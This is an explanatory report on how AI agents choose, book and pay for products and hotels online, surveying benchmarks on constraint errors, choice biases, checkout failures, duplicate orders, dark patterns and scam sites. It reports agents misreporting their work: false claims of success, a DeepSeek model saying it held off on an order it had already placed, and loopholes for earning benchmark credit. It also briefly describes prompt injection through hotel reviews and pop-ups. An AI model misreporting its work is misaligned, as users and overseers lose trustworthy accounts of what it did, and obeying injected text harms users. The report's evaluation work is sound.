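Choosing what to buy or book can be harder for an agent than placing the order. *WebMall* (Peeters, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) reports results for GPT-5.4 in four simulated electronics shops. The model completed every task that specified the exact product to put in the cart or buy, but its best completion rate was 63% when it had to find the cheapest suitable offer.

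The agent chooses in four stages. It turns the request into constraints, finds candidates, checks each candidate against each constraint, and ranks the ones that pass. On the hotel errand, the constraints are the city, the two nights, free cancellation and a total of at most €300. The request doesn't specify how to rank the rooms that meet all four.

### Turning a request into constraints

An agent can make a mistake before it visits any shop. *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* (Hallak, Ziser and Chechik, 2026) lists 19 ways that product advice can fail. In one example, a parent wants a car with at least six seats for under $20,000. The model notes both requirements correctly, then searches for cars with at least five seats. The parent can still end up with the wrong car even if every later step is sound. A model can also add a constraint, for example by treating "SUV or minivan" as "SUV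 only", and so hide good options from the parent.

Strong models seem to make few such mistakes when the requirement is explicit and the answer is short. Hallak and colleagues checked 3,129 car recommendations from seven models against stated requirements for the transmission or driven wheels, but had enough evidence to judge only 390. They confirmed 34 violations, none of them by GPT-5 or Claude Opus. Only 80 of the judged recommendations came from GPT-5, and even if those were independent, finding no violations would be consistent with an error rate of nearly 4%.

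A web agent also has to remember each constraint across dozens of pages, and OpenWebRL's agents sometimes forgot one. One remedy is constraint tracking, in which the harness keeps the conditions in a separate list, in the user's own words, and the agent checks each one again just before the committing step. Letting an agent keep notes doesn't always help. In WebMall, a notepad raised GPT-5.4's completion rate from 54% to 63% on cheapest-offer tasks but lowered it from 64% to 55% on vague requests. The benchmark has only 91 tasks in five groups, so each change may be a difference of only two or three tasks.

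Other conditions are missing from the list because the person didn't mention them. An agent asked for a dentist's appointment "next week" may book a time when the person is at work. According to *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026), agents given no preference often picked products priced below the median. It's generally reasonable to assume that a person wants to save money, but that's a poor assumption for an anniversary trip.

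*AgenticShop* (Kim, Heo and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents use what they know about a person, starting from the purchases and reviews of real Amazon customers. A model turned each customer's history into a description of their tastes, a shopping request and a checklist covering brand, price, reviews, function, appearance and delivery. The agent received the description and the request but not the checklist, then searched the open web for products. A judge model counted how many checklist items each product met.

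The best system met 38% of the checklist when the request described a particular product, about 30% when it named only a type of product, such as headphones, and 21% when there was no request. SeeAct, one of the web agents, found the right brand and type 88% of the time when it had the exact product name, but met only 37% of the checklist, so finding the product was not the main difficulty. About 70% of the failures on price were products over the customer's budget. Kim and colleagues suggest that agents struggle to add up prices, shipping, taxes and discounts from different parts of a page.

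These scores understate how well the agents chose products, because about a third of SeeAct's product links failed, mostly by leading to pages that didn't exist. The systems also date from 2025 or earlier, and nobody measured how much of the checklist a human shopper would have met.

### Stopping the search too early

An agent that compares prices correctly can still overpay if it never finds the cheapest offer. WebMall's shops contain 4,421 offers taken from real online shops, and each shop has different descriptions and menus. On searches for specific products, 90% of the offers GPT-5.4 returned were correct on average, but it found only 80% of those it should have found.

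Agents may also stop once they have something acceptable. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built an artificial market where customers' agents exchange messages with agents for restaurants or contractors, receive proposals and pay for one. A customer's gain from a purchase is

gain = value × fit − price

where fit is 1 if the order includes everything the customer required and 0 otherwise. Every model accepted the first proposal it received between 60% and 100% of the time, and rarely accepted the third. A business therefore gained more from answering quickly than from making a better offer.

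Longer lists of search results didn't help. When the number of results rose from 3 to 100 in the restaurant market, customers' total gain fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many were listed. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them but got no better outcomes.

Taking the first acceptable offer does satisfy a request for "a room under €300". The cost depends on how much prices vary. Suppose the total for a suitable room in Lisbon is equally likely to fall anywhere between €200 and €300. The first suitable room then costs €250 on average, while the cheapest of k rooms costs

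200 + 100 ÷ (k + 1)

That is €225 for three rooms and about €209 for ten. Looking at ten more saves only another €4, so an agent should compare several rooms but doesn't need to compare them all.

### When the page doesn't settle the question

The agent also has to match each price to the exact variant it applies to. If it combines the price of the Lisbon hotel's €124 non-refundable rate with the cancellation terms of the €141 rate, it will book the wrong rate even though it found the right hotel.

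Sometimes the merchant hasn't published enough information for even a careful reader to decide. *Get In, Decide, Prove*, a pilot study from autumn 2026 by de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, asked three questions about merchants' websites: can an agent reach the offer, do the published terms establish whether it meets the buyer's instructions, and would there be evidence afterwards of what the agent had agreed to? The researchers work for a company, Evolutionairy AI, and say that the pilot neither validates their measurements nor ranks merchants.

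They tested the first question with the access census described earlier. On 30 September, they sent two automated visitors, both of which identified themselves, to each site's home page and counted the sites that neither could read. The high rate for travel sites comes from only 35 sites. The rate was 8.4% for hotels and other lodging, which the census counted separately and which matter more to the Lisbon errand. The census covered only home pages, on one day and from one place in Canada. They sent no visitors that hid their identity, so the census can't show that sites refused visitors for identifying themselves.

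Researchers paired each of four large merchants with one concrete set of buyer's instructions containing seven conditions. A condition was determinate if the merchant's pages settled it either way, indeterminate if the pages were readable but didn't settle it, and unknown if the agent couldn't read them. No merchant's pages settled all seven. An airline had one page promising cancellation without penalty within 24 hours and another stating that part of the fare was not refundable. A hotel mentioned a mandatory nightly fee for its default dates but not for the dates requested.

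At a resort, the task was to book three nights within a fixed budget. The page gave a nightly rate and stated that it included a mandatory charge, but didn't mention tax. An agent could read every word and still not know whether the stay was affordable. The Lisbon errand would have the same problem if the hotel didn't state its city tax:

| Condition | What the hotel's pages state | Status |
|---|---|---|
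| Nights of 14 and 15 May | Room available from 14 to 16 May | Met |
| Free cancellation | Free until 11 May at the €141 rate | Met at this rate only |
| No more than €300 in total | €282 plus city tax, amount not given | Undecided |

Any tax above €18 would break the limit. The agent can look for the total on a later page if getting there doesn't commit the person to anything. If the total is still missing, the agent should ask the person or decline the room rather than assume the tax will be small.

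The agent could have rejected the resort without knowing the tax, because the buyer needed free cancellation until the day before arrival and the resort's clearly stated rule didn't allow it. One failed condition is enough to reject an offer, so an agent can save time by checking the clearest conditions first.

De Valois-Franklin and colleagues then applied fixed rules to 330 merchants, nearly all of them retailers. The imaginary buyer wanted one item delivered to New York for no more than 25% above the displayed price. The total including tax and shipping could be determined at only 18 merchants. With the simpler of the two programs used to visit the sites, the total was indeterminate at 178 merchants, because of tax at 137 and shipping at 41. At the other 134, the program couldn't find or read the right page, or the rules didn't produce a verdict.

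The figure of 18 probably overstates the problem for a real agent. The software never opened a cart, and some of these shops work out the tax at checkout, where an agent could see the total before paying. An audit of 192 verdicts on costs, delivery and returns also agreed with only 62% of them, mostly because the rules had failed terms that the page did state. Still, an agent choosing between ten shops from their product pages will often be comparing incomplete prices.

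On the third question, none of the four large merchants provided a signed offer that could later prove what terms the page had displayed before purchase, so the only evidence was the agent's own record.

### What tips the final choice

Often several products meet every stated condition, and the agent has to use its own judgement. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) studied this step with ACES, a mock shop that displays eight products in two rows of four. They asked agents to pick a good product for a typical person, with no other requirements. For each of eight kinds of product, they created 500 versions of the page, randomly varying positions, prices, ratings, review counts and labels. This random variation let them measure how much each feature affected the choice.

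They modelled the chance of choosing product j as

exp(Uⱼ) ÷ sum of exp(Uₖ) over all eight products

where U adds up the effects of a product's position, labels, price, rating and reviews. An effect of size β multiplies the odds of being chosen by exp(β). For Claude Sonnet 4, the label "Overall Pick" has an effect of 1.06, which multiplies the odds by 2.89 and raises a 10% chance to 24.3%. The table shows what other changes do to a product that starts with a 10% chance. The figures for the top row and the price cut are calculated from the published effects.

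| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves from bottom row to top row | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |
| Gains an "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating rises by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Price falls by 10% | 11.6% | 11.6% | 12.3% |
| Gains a "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

When Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1 did the shopping, a seller whose product moved up a row could roughly double the price without losing sales. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference, and position still mattered when they received a plain text list instead of a page. But these models almost never broke an explicit instruction about budget, colour or brand, so the bias mainly affects choices the person left open. If the person wants the lowest total, the harness can calculate the totals and sort the shortlist by them, so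 the order on the page no longer matters.

Position doesn't always have such a large effect. In Magentic Marketplace, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each of three identical businesses about equally often, whatever their order in the search results.

More recently, *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on searches for products, hotels and academic papers. Every model favoured some websites over others, even when the results met the same requirements and appeared in the same position. Ten of the 12 preferred Booking.com, and half avoided Expedia.

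A preference for certain sites could outweigh the user's requirements. Song and colleagues looked at pairs of results where one met one fewer requirement than the other and the agent chose only one of the two. When the worse result came from a site the model preferred and the better one from a site it avoided, agents typically chose the worse result 68% of the time. When the sites were reversed, they chose the worse result 2% of the time. Changing only the source shown for a result also changed how often agents chose it.

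An agent may have good reason to trust one site more than another when information is missing, for example if a search result doesn't mention the refund policy. When Song and colleagues supplied missing information, the preference weakened, which suggests that agents were partly using a site's name to guess what was missing. Opening both hotels' pages before choosing should also help, because it can give the agent the missing details.

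Ordinary sales wording also affects the choice. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (*A Cue's Hidden Price*, 2026) asked models to choose between two matched products, added a line such as a best-seller claim to one, and raised its price until the models chose it only half the time. At equal prices, the models chose the product with the added line at least 95% of the time for each of six kinds of wording, but the price increase needed to cancel the effect ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. On a $150 pair of headphones, the strongest wording would offset a price increase of about $32. Most of the models were older ones, such as GPT-4o.

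### Agents compared with human shoppers

People also favour the first product they see and are swayed by labels, so an agent's biases matter most if they are stronger than its user's. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 models with 30 people on the same 50 pairs of products. People's choices changed by 4 percentage points when a product was shown first, 5 when it had a better rating, 9.4 when it was cheaper, and 9.9 when it carried a line such as "This product is a best seller!" The effects on agents were often several times larger, and the largest exceeded 90 points.

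A large effect on an agent's choices can be reasonable. If two products cost the same and differ only in their ratings, choosing the better-rated one every time is sensible. But the order in which an agent opens two pages has no bearing on which product is better. Agents may also respond to price much as people do. In ACES, a 1% price rise cut a product's sales by about 1.6% to 2.2%, which Allouah and colleagues describe as similar to estimates for human shoppers.

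These comparisons cover only the final choice between products already on the screen. An agent that checks ten hotels and is somewhat biased between the last two may still serve its user better than a person who checks only two. The comparisons also used models from 2025, and newer ones may be more or less biased.

### When many agents share a bias

One person's odd preferences have little effect on a market because other people have different ones, but agents built on the same model are likely to share theirs. Even different models may have similar preferences, since their developers use much of the same training data and similar methods, as *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) points out. In an experiment in *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025), 45% of the products agents selected were duplicates, compared with 23% for people doing the same tasks.

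In ACES, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the same fitness watch from eight options 45% of the time, while some brands of stapler were never chosen. If 100 people sent such agents to book a room in Lisbon for the same weekend, 45 of the agents might choose the same hotel. If that hotel had 20 rooms left, 25 agents would have to start again, and the hotel would have good reason to raise its price. A model update can also shift demand suddenly. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from products in the bottom row to those in the top row.

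Markets may correct some of this. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) describes a simulated freight market in which prices, capacity and ratings respond to the agents' choices. The agents' choices were extremely similar at first, but how long this lasted depended on the market's rules, not on which models took part. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue more generally that using one algorithm for every decision of a certain type is less harmful than critics suppose. Their main examples are hiring, lending and criminal justice, where the people being judged can't respond by cutting their prices.

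A shared bias is also easier to fix than a million separate ones, because a single change to the model or harness corrects it for every user. But somebody has to notice it first. If a bias adds €5 to each of a million bookings, customers lose €5 million in total, but each of them sees only a suitable room at an acceptable price.

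## Filling in forms and placing the order

An agent that has chosen the right product can still fail to order it. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Chung, Byun and colleagues (2026) measured the two abilities separately. On their shopping site, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right product in 98.9% of tasks but completed only 82.8%.

One benchmark has ten websites modelled on real ones, with 180 tasks for each. Exactly one item on the site fits each request, and the software records every page the agent opens and every action it takes. The benchmark counts the item as found if it was the last one the agent opened before it first tried to act. It counts the task as completed only if the site's final state is also correct, for example if a booking has the right details.

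| Site and model | Found the item | Completed the task | Failures before finding it | Failures afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 82.8% | 2 | 29 |
| Shopping, GPT-5.4 | 95.6% | 78.9% | 8 | 30 |
| Food delivery, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.8% | 86.1% | 4 | 21 |
| Food delivery, GPT-5.4 | 97.2% | 81.1% | 5 | 29 |
| Accommodation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.3% | 87.2% | 12 | 11 |
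| Accommodation, GPT-5.4 | 91.7% | 88.3% | 15 | 6 |

The last two columns are calculated from the percentages. On these three sites, 61 of Claude's 79 failures came after it had found the item. Fewer of these late failures happened when booking accommodation, perhaps because booking a room involves no cart and fewer options than ordering a meal or a product.

The test was easier than shopping on a real site. Its sites never loaded slowly or ran out of stock, and some shopping tasks ended once the product was in the cart. An agent also passed if it reached the right final page but didn't make the last click. Chung and colleagues adopted this rule because some agents wouldn't press the final button, like those in ClawBench that stopped before submission. The share of orders that agents actually placed would therefore be lower than the pass rate.

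### From dates to receipt

A checkout gives an agent many chances to make a mistake, and some are much easier for the user to spot than others.

| Step | Possible mistake | When the user might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | Right day, wrong month | Before payment, if they read the summary |
| Quantity | Two items instead of one | In the cart, or on delivery |
| Guest or passenger | Account holder's name instead of the traveller's | At check-in |
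| Address | An old address saved as the default | When the parcel doesn't arrive |
| Add-ons | Breakfast or insurance left selected | In the total, if they know what it should be |
| Payment | The wrong saved card | On the card statement |
| Submission | Form rejected, or sent twice | When a confirmation is missing or a second one arrives |
| Receipt | A general "thank you" page taken for a confirmation | When they look for a booking number |

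A wrong name or address usually doesn't change the total, so a user who checks only the price before approving the payment will miss the error.

Entering dates can take up much of a booking. In one published run, a model trained by Awadallah and colleagues needed 16 actions to check whether a hotel on Orbitz had a room. Seven of these were for entering the dates: one to open the calendar, four to reach October and two to pick the days. For the Lisbon errand, a calendar that opens in December 2026 needs five clicks to reach May 2027. If one click doesn't register, the agent may book Wednesday 14 April instead of Friday 14 May.

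Booking a flight can also involve a seat map, where availability changes as other customers book and some prices appear only after a click. PPC Land describes a January 2026 analysis by Alex Imas and Andrey Fradkin, who watched the agent in ChatGPT Atlas try to book a flight. The attempt took far longer than a person would have needed and ended in errors.

### The right decision and the wrong click

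Some mistakes that look like poor judgement come from the harness. Han (2026), in *WebFovea*, describes an agent that used Claude Opus 4.6 to look up information on live websites. At first, every click landed at three-quarters of the intended distance from the left and top edges of the page. The harness sent screenshots 1,920 pixels wide, but the model's provider shrank them to about 1,440 pixels before passing them to the model. The model gave accurate positions on the smaller image, and the harness applied them to the full-sized page. A click meant for 800 pixels across and 600 down would land at 600 and 450, which could be a different date on a calendar.

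After Han corrected the scaling, three clicks that had missed by 122–189 pixels landed within 5 pixels of their targets. The new version of the agent solved 20 of 24 practice tasks, up from 8, but that version also included other changes.

Several of the other faults could easily occur at a checkout:

- The browser draws some drop-down menus outside the page, so their options never appear in the screenshot. In one task, the model clicked the same menu nine times and gave up.
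- Typed text goes to whichever field is active. If the click before it narrowly misses, the text ends up in another field or nowhere.
- The harness told the model that ending its text with a line break would press Enter, but never pressed the key. This affected 22% of typing actions.
- Some embedded frames, which display one page inside another, ignored clicks. In other cases a click worked but the harness reported no change, so the model abandoned an action that had succeeded.

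The last fault is especially worrying for purchases because shops often put card fields in embedded frames. If an agent wrongly believes that its click on "Pay" did nothing, it may click again.

Han's final version selects menu options directly and reads each field back after filling it in. Across four submissions to a competition, the agent's score rose from 31 to 57 out of 100 with the same model. Han also had to make the harness enforce limits, because better feedback was not enough. In one test, the model's replies acknowledged messages from the harness that its clicks were having no effect, but it kept repeating the clicks, and all ten tasks still failed. None of these tasks involved buying anything, so the results show what can go wrong in a form but not how often such errors spoil an order.

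### Failures that change the account

A web agent that fails at a task can waste the user's time or make a change the user has to undo. Zhang, Prasad and colleagues (2026), from Amazon and Pennsylvania State University, counted both kinds of failure in *A Functionality-Grounded Benchmark for Evaluating Web Agents in E-commerce Domains*. They tested seven agents on 400 requests on the live Amazon site. Besides searching, the agents had to complete tasks such as adding a delivery address, starting a wish list or setting up automatic top-ups for a gift card. The researchers called a failure harmful if it made an unwanted change, such as saving the wrong address, and benign if it changed nothing.

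The agents, which used models from 2025 or earlier, completed between 42% and 60% of requests, and between 4% and 9% of requests ended in a harmful failure. On requests to buy a product or put it in the cart, the harmful share rose to between 13% and 23%. GPT-4.1 had the highest success rate overall. Its percentages on these product requests imply 49 successes, 16 benign failures and 12 harmful ones, so 43% of its failures there left an unwanted change.

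A model graded the attempts, and its grades matched people's on 92.5% of a sample of 120. Since the model's error rate is about as high as the overall rate of harmful failures, small differences between the agents are weak evidence that one is more reliable than another.

In one harmful failure, an agent using Claude 3.7 added two Coach bags to the cart when the user wanted one. It clicked "Add to cart" in the search results, didn't detect that this had worked, and added the bag again from the product's page. The second bag would be obvious to a user who looked at the cart. A wrong address saved to the account could do more damage, because it might also misdirect later orders.

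### When a page fails to load

Websites can also fail when the agent has made no mistake. In *WAREX*, Kara, Faisal and Nath (2025) placed software between agents and websites to cause faults. A network error delayed a page by 10 seconds and replaced it with an error page. A server error returned the standard message that the site had an internal problem. The table shows the percentage of tasks that agents using GPT-4o completed on three existing benchmarks.

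| Benchmark | No fault | Server error | Network error | Network error, agent told to refresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 12.4 | 5.3 | 3.7 | 7.1 |
| REAL | 17.0 | 7.1 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| WebVoyager | 42.0 | 30.0 | 2.0 | 41.0 |

Network errors cut success by 70% to 95%, and server errors by 29% to 58%. Many agents gave up where a person would have reloaded the page. Telling agents to refresh almost eliminated the loss from network errors on WebVoyager but didn't help on REAL. Delaying the scripts that make buttons work had little effect on WebVoyager's live sites but did more harm on the other two benchmarks.

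Kara and colleagues also added a pop-up that offered free bitcoin and led to another website. GPT-4o clicked the pop-up's button in 97% of REAL's 112 tasks, and two other models did so in 87% and 98%. The agents usually dealt correctly with harmless pop-ups that had a close button.

GPT-4o is an old model that failed most of these tasks even without faults, so current agents may cope better. Training can also help. In the 2026 version of *WAREX*, Kara, Faisal and Nath trained a small model on examples of successful recovery from errors, which raised its recovery rate by 88.9% relative to its earlier rate.

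Refreshing is good advice on a search page, but trying again can be expensive on the page that places the order.

### How one order becomes two

On the hotel errand, the dangerous case unfolds like this:

1. The agent clicks "Complete booking", and the browser sends the form.
2. The hotel's server records the reservation.
3. The connection drops before the confirmation page arrives, so the browser shows an error.
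4. The agent sees no booking number, returns to the form and clicks again.
5. The server records a second reservation, and this time the confirmation page loads.

The agent now has a booking number and reports success, but the person has two rooms booked for a total of €580. They can cancel one for free until 11 May if they notice the second confirmation email. At the non-refundable rate, the mistake would cost them €256.

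If an error appears when the agent places an order, it can't tell from the error alone whether the order failed, went through or is still in progress. *RetryBench* (2026) explains that trying again completes the purchase if the order failed and creates a duplicate otherwise.

#### Checking the order history

An agent that gets no confirmation can avoid booking twice by checking the list of bookings before it tries again. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested nine recent models on six simulated services, including billing and email. The models called software tools instead of using web pages, and were told to carry out every action exactly once. When an action had succeeded but the reply was lost, the strongest models almost always checked before retrying and created duplicates in 0.5% of runs, compared with 18% for weaker models.

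Checking the order history before ordering again fails if the first order is still in progress. The agent finds nothing in the history and orders again, and then both orders go through. In this situation, even the strongest models placed duplicate orders in 56% of runs.

Li proves that checking alone can't solve the problem. Consider an agent that will always order again if nothing has appeared after ten minutes. If the first order takes eleven minutes, everything the agent sees before it retries is the same as if that order had failed, so it will buy twice. A longer wait only moves the limit. Waiting is safe only when the shop guarantees a maximum delay:

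safe wait = longest time an order can take to go through + longest time it can take to appear in the history

If these limits are two and three minutes, the agent should wait five minutes before it checks for the booking. Few services publish such limits. Without them, an agent that finds no booking should tell the person that the order may still go through, and let them decide what to do.

Developers can also make the problem worse by having the harness retry failed requests automatically. In Li's tests, automatic retries that the model couldn't see reduced the share of tasks completed without a duplicate from 72% to 50%.

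#### Using a one-time request key

A one-time request key, or idempotency key, is a unique code that lets the shop recognise a repeated order. The server stores the key from the first request along with the result. If another request arrives with the same key, the server returns the original result instead of creating a new order. In step 5 of the hotel example, the agent would receive the confirmation for the first room.

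When Li changed the simulated services so that every action accepted a key, the agents used one in 98% of runs. The overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates occurred when an agent left the key off its first attempt or changed it on the retry.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes calculating the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, the order details and the time period in which the action takes place. If a retry falls into the next period, the key changes and the server treats the retry as a new order. If the periods are too long, the server may ignore a second order that the customer wanted.

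A web agent that only fills in forms can't add this protection to a shop that doesn't support it. A shop can build a key into its checkout page, but an agent that goes back to the cart and starts a new checkout may receive a new key. Systems designed for agents can also lack this protection. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) examines a checkout system whose ordinary web interface requires a key. The version for AI tools doesn't enforce that requirement, so a repeated message can repeat both the payment and the order.

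### When agents wrongly report success

Li's agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs in which they created a duplicate. A user who relied on that report would have no reason to look for a second charge.

In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) measured false reports more broadly on seven websites that they ran themselves. Agents attempted 519 tasks both on the normal sites and on versions with a fault that a competent person could work around, such as a temporary error or a false "Saved" message. The researchers judged each attempt by the data on the server, regardless of what the agent reported or the page displayed.

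Six agents lost 23 percentage points on average when the researchers introduced faults. People lost 10 points on their first attempts at a subset of 140 tasks. The next table shows how often four of the agents were wrong when they declared a run with faults finished.

| Model | Share of "finished" runs that had failed |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65% |
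| GPT-5.4 mini | 85% |

These rates are much higher than a user should normally expect, because all these runs contained a fault. They do show how bad the agents were at noticing the faults.

False success responses, in which the website indicated that an action had worked although nothing had changed on the server, caused the most failures. Agents failed in 70% of these runs. In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a return on an Amazon-style shop, received a false success response and finished without checking the order's status. A real customer might discover the problem only when the refund didn't arrive. Most of the agents stopped on their own, so giving them more time probably wouldn't help. Yin and colleagues recommend that agents reread the relevant record before finishing.

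A more capable model doesn't necessarily give more informative reports of whether it completed a task. *CURA* (2026) compares two agents on 361 computer tasks. Qwen3.7-plus completed 80.3% of them and never reported a failure. Its claims of success were right 80.7% of the time, so a user learned almost nothing from them beyond the agent's average success rate. The much weaker UI-TARS-1.5-7B reported failure 142 times, though only 45% of its claims of success were right. Agents tested on disrupted web pages in *StressWeb* (2026) claimed up to 5.3 times as many successes as they achieved.

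An agent can also wrongly suggest that it held off on placing an order. In a run from *SEAM* (2026), a DeepSeek model ordered a paraffin ointment for a man who smoked in bed, which is a fire risk. It then told its user that it had "stopped short of confirming" because of a safety concern. In fact, it had already placed the order and had withheld only a reply to a colleague. This could be worse than a false claim of success, because the user might see no need to cancel.

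Developers have begun to track agents' false claims that a task is complete. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Anthropic's safety reports for its Claude 5 models include a score for these claims, and OpenAI's report for GPT-5.6 lists overclaiming success as a form of misaligned behaviour.

### What proves that an order exists

The agent's own report is weak evidence that it placed the order. A "thank you" message is only slightly better, because a page can display one even if the server has saved nothing. A booking number is stronger evidence, since the seller's system normally issues it when it creates the order, but it doesn't prove that the details are right.

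The seller's current record is usually the best evidence an agent can get that an order went through correctly. After booking the Lisbon room, the agent should open the reservation on a newly loaded page, check that its status is confirmed, and compare the details with the original request, as it would on the confirmation page. A confirmation email lets the person check the same details without relying on the agent. A card charge is less useful, because a bank may show a pending payment for an order that failed.

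Independent checks seem to reduce false reports of success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports a false success rate of 3% in settings where a separate process could verify the agent's actions, compared with 44–52% where the agent worked alone. The tasks also differed, so verification may not explain the whole gap.

Even a correct record doesn't show that the agent followed the expected route. *OSWorld 2.0* describes a search of its tasks for loopholes, such as access to browser storage, that could let an agent earn credit without doing what the user had asked. An agent may also make the same reservation twice, and each copy would look correct by itself, so after any error at the step that places the order or booking, the agent should check the whole list of bookings.

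## Pages that mislead or attack the agent

An agent can fill in every field correctly and still make a bad purchase if someone designed the page to mislead it. On the hotel errand, the checkout may have travel insurance already ticked. This is a dark pattern, a design that steers visitors into choices they didn't intend, and it works on both people and agents. The site may also be a scam with no hotel behind it, which succeeds if the agent doesn't check whether the seller is real. Or a guest review may contain a prompt injection, text written to give the agent instructions. The model can mistake these for the user's instructions because it receives the user's request and the page's text together.

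### Dark patterns

Ersoy, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents*, tested agents on TrickyArena, a set of four websites they built: a shop, a news site, a streaming service and a health portal. The researchers could switch 14 dark patterns on and off. One added a warranty to the cart without asking, and an agent fell for this if it checked out without removing the warranty. Six agents, all using GPT-4o, made three attempts at each of 88 combinations of a task and a single dark pattern. On average, they fell for the dark pattern 41% of the time. Of the 88 combinations, 50 were in the shop, according to *Before Acting, Change the State* (2026).

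The average combines very different agents. Skyvern fell for 72% of the dark patterns and Browser Use for 69%, compared with 12% for Agent-E, which completed only about 30% of its tasks. Recordings showed that the weaker agents avoided dark patterns mostly because they got stuck at a pop-up or failed before reaching the checkout. Browser Use completed about 60% of its tasks and fell for the dark pattern in more than three-quarters of those. As agents get better at reaching the checkout, they may fall for more of the dark patterns there.

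Dark patterns can also reinforce each other. Browser Use ignored an advertisement asking for donations when it was the only dark pattern on the site, but clicked "donate now" when the site also opened several pop-up windows.

De Valois-Franklin and colleagues claim that dark patterns steer agents more readily than people, citing a Stanford study called *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025). *DECEPTICON* tested six agents on 600 generated tasks and 100 tasks on saved copies of real websites. The researchers also had 200 people make 1,600 attempts at the same kinds of task. Every dark pattern was avoidable, and the agents completed nearly every task when the researchers removed the dark patterns from the generated sites.

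In *SusBench*, Guo, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found no such gap between agents and people. They inserted dark patterns into 55 live consumer websites, and 25 of their 29 human participants believed the patterns came from the sites themselves. The table shows how often people and agents fell for the dark patterns. The DECEPTICON figures are for the generated tasks.

| Type of dark pattern | People, DECEPTICON | Agents, DECEPTICON | People, SusBench | Agents, SusBench |
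|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 31.0% | 59.6–78.5% | 32.5% | 31.7–37.6% |
| Extras added or selected in advance | 54.5% | 50.0–86.2% | 55.9% | 63.3–86.7% |
| Misleading signs of popularity | 17.7% | 60.0–94.1% | 9.1% | 6.1–7.4% |

People fell for about a third of the dark patterns in both studies, so the difference between the studies is in their results for agents. One possible reason is that Cuvin and colleagues used an agent's trial run to make each generated page harder, which may have produced traps that work especially well on agents. But agents also did worse than people on the copies of real websites, falling for 55–71% of the dark patterns, compared with 33% for people. SusBench had few human participants, so it could have missed a moderate difference between agents and people.

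The studies do agree about extras such as insurance. Agents left them in the order at least half the time, and so did more than half of the people. The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be more careful.

How an agent reads the page also affects which traps it falls for. In SusBench, agents that worked only from screenshots dismissed 66% of pop-up advertisements, while Browser Use, which also reads the page code, dismissed at least 93%. The code probably revealed close buttons that were hard to see. With Gemini or Claude, Browser Use did much worse on advertisements disguised as ordinary buttons. Its software sometimes outlined the button without the small "Advertisement" label above it.

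Warnings help agents, but not enough to match people. When Cuvin and colleagues added a description of dark patterns to the agents' instructions, the average success rate on the generated tasks rose from 23% to 43%. It reached 58% when a second model examined each page and pointed out suspicious elements. People succeeded 81% of the time without any warning.

A check in the harness could catch pre-ticked extras more dependably. If the Lisbon hotel's site adds €9 of insurance, the total rises from €290 to €299. A check on the budget alone would miss this because the total is still under the €300 limit. Comparing every line of the order with the request would catch the insurance however the page presents it.

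That check can't find a fee the page hasn't disclosed. In SusBench, people and agents together avoided hidden costs and options only 11% of the time. Since May 2025, a US rule has required sellers of short-term lodging and live-event tickets to display the total price, as de Valois-Franklin and colleagues note. But that total may exclude government charges, which the seller has to disclose only before the customer agrees to pay.

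### Fake shops and scam listings

A scam can succeed even if the agent does exactly what its user asked. *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a sponsored result in Google Search that led to a fake shop using the name of the supermarket chain ALDI. The shop was selling a television on wheels that the real chain doesn't stock. An agent looking for that television could have clicked the same result.

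Scam sites disappear quickly, so Wu and colleagues rebuilt 363 of them from reports and archived pages, along with 53 legitimate sites. They gave agents ordinary errands on these sites and counted an agent as deceived if it took the final step, such as paying or submitting a password. The deception rate ranged from 11% with GPT-5.6 Luna to 35% with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

The agents complied with 28% of scams that asked for a payment, but with only 2% of those that asked for passwords, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet.

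Agents seem able to recognise most of the scams that deceive them. When Wu and colleagues asked the same models directly whether a site was legitimate, the models identified 97% of the scams, including 95% of those that had deceived them. In 45% of the runs where an agent was deceived, it had already mentioned a specific risk. One agent paid a site 200 roubles after noting that the site required this payment to release a 100-rouble bonus.

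Agents that went ahead despite a concern usually said they did so because the user had asked them to, and sometimes treated a spending limit as approval for unexpected fees. On the hotel errand, an agent reasoning this way might send a €290 deposit to a stranger's personal account because the user had allowed up to €300. Only 13 of 492 runs that ended in deception included a visit to a page with the seller's terms, reviews or contact details.

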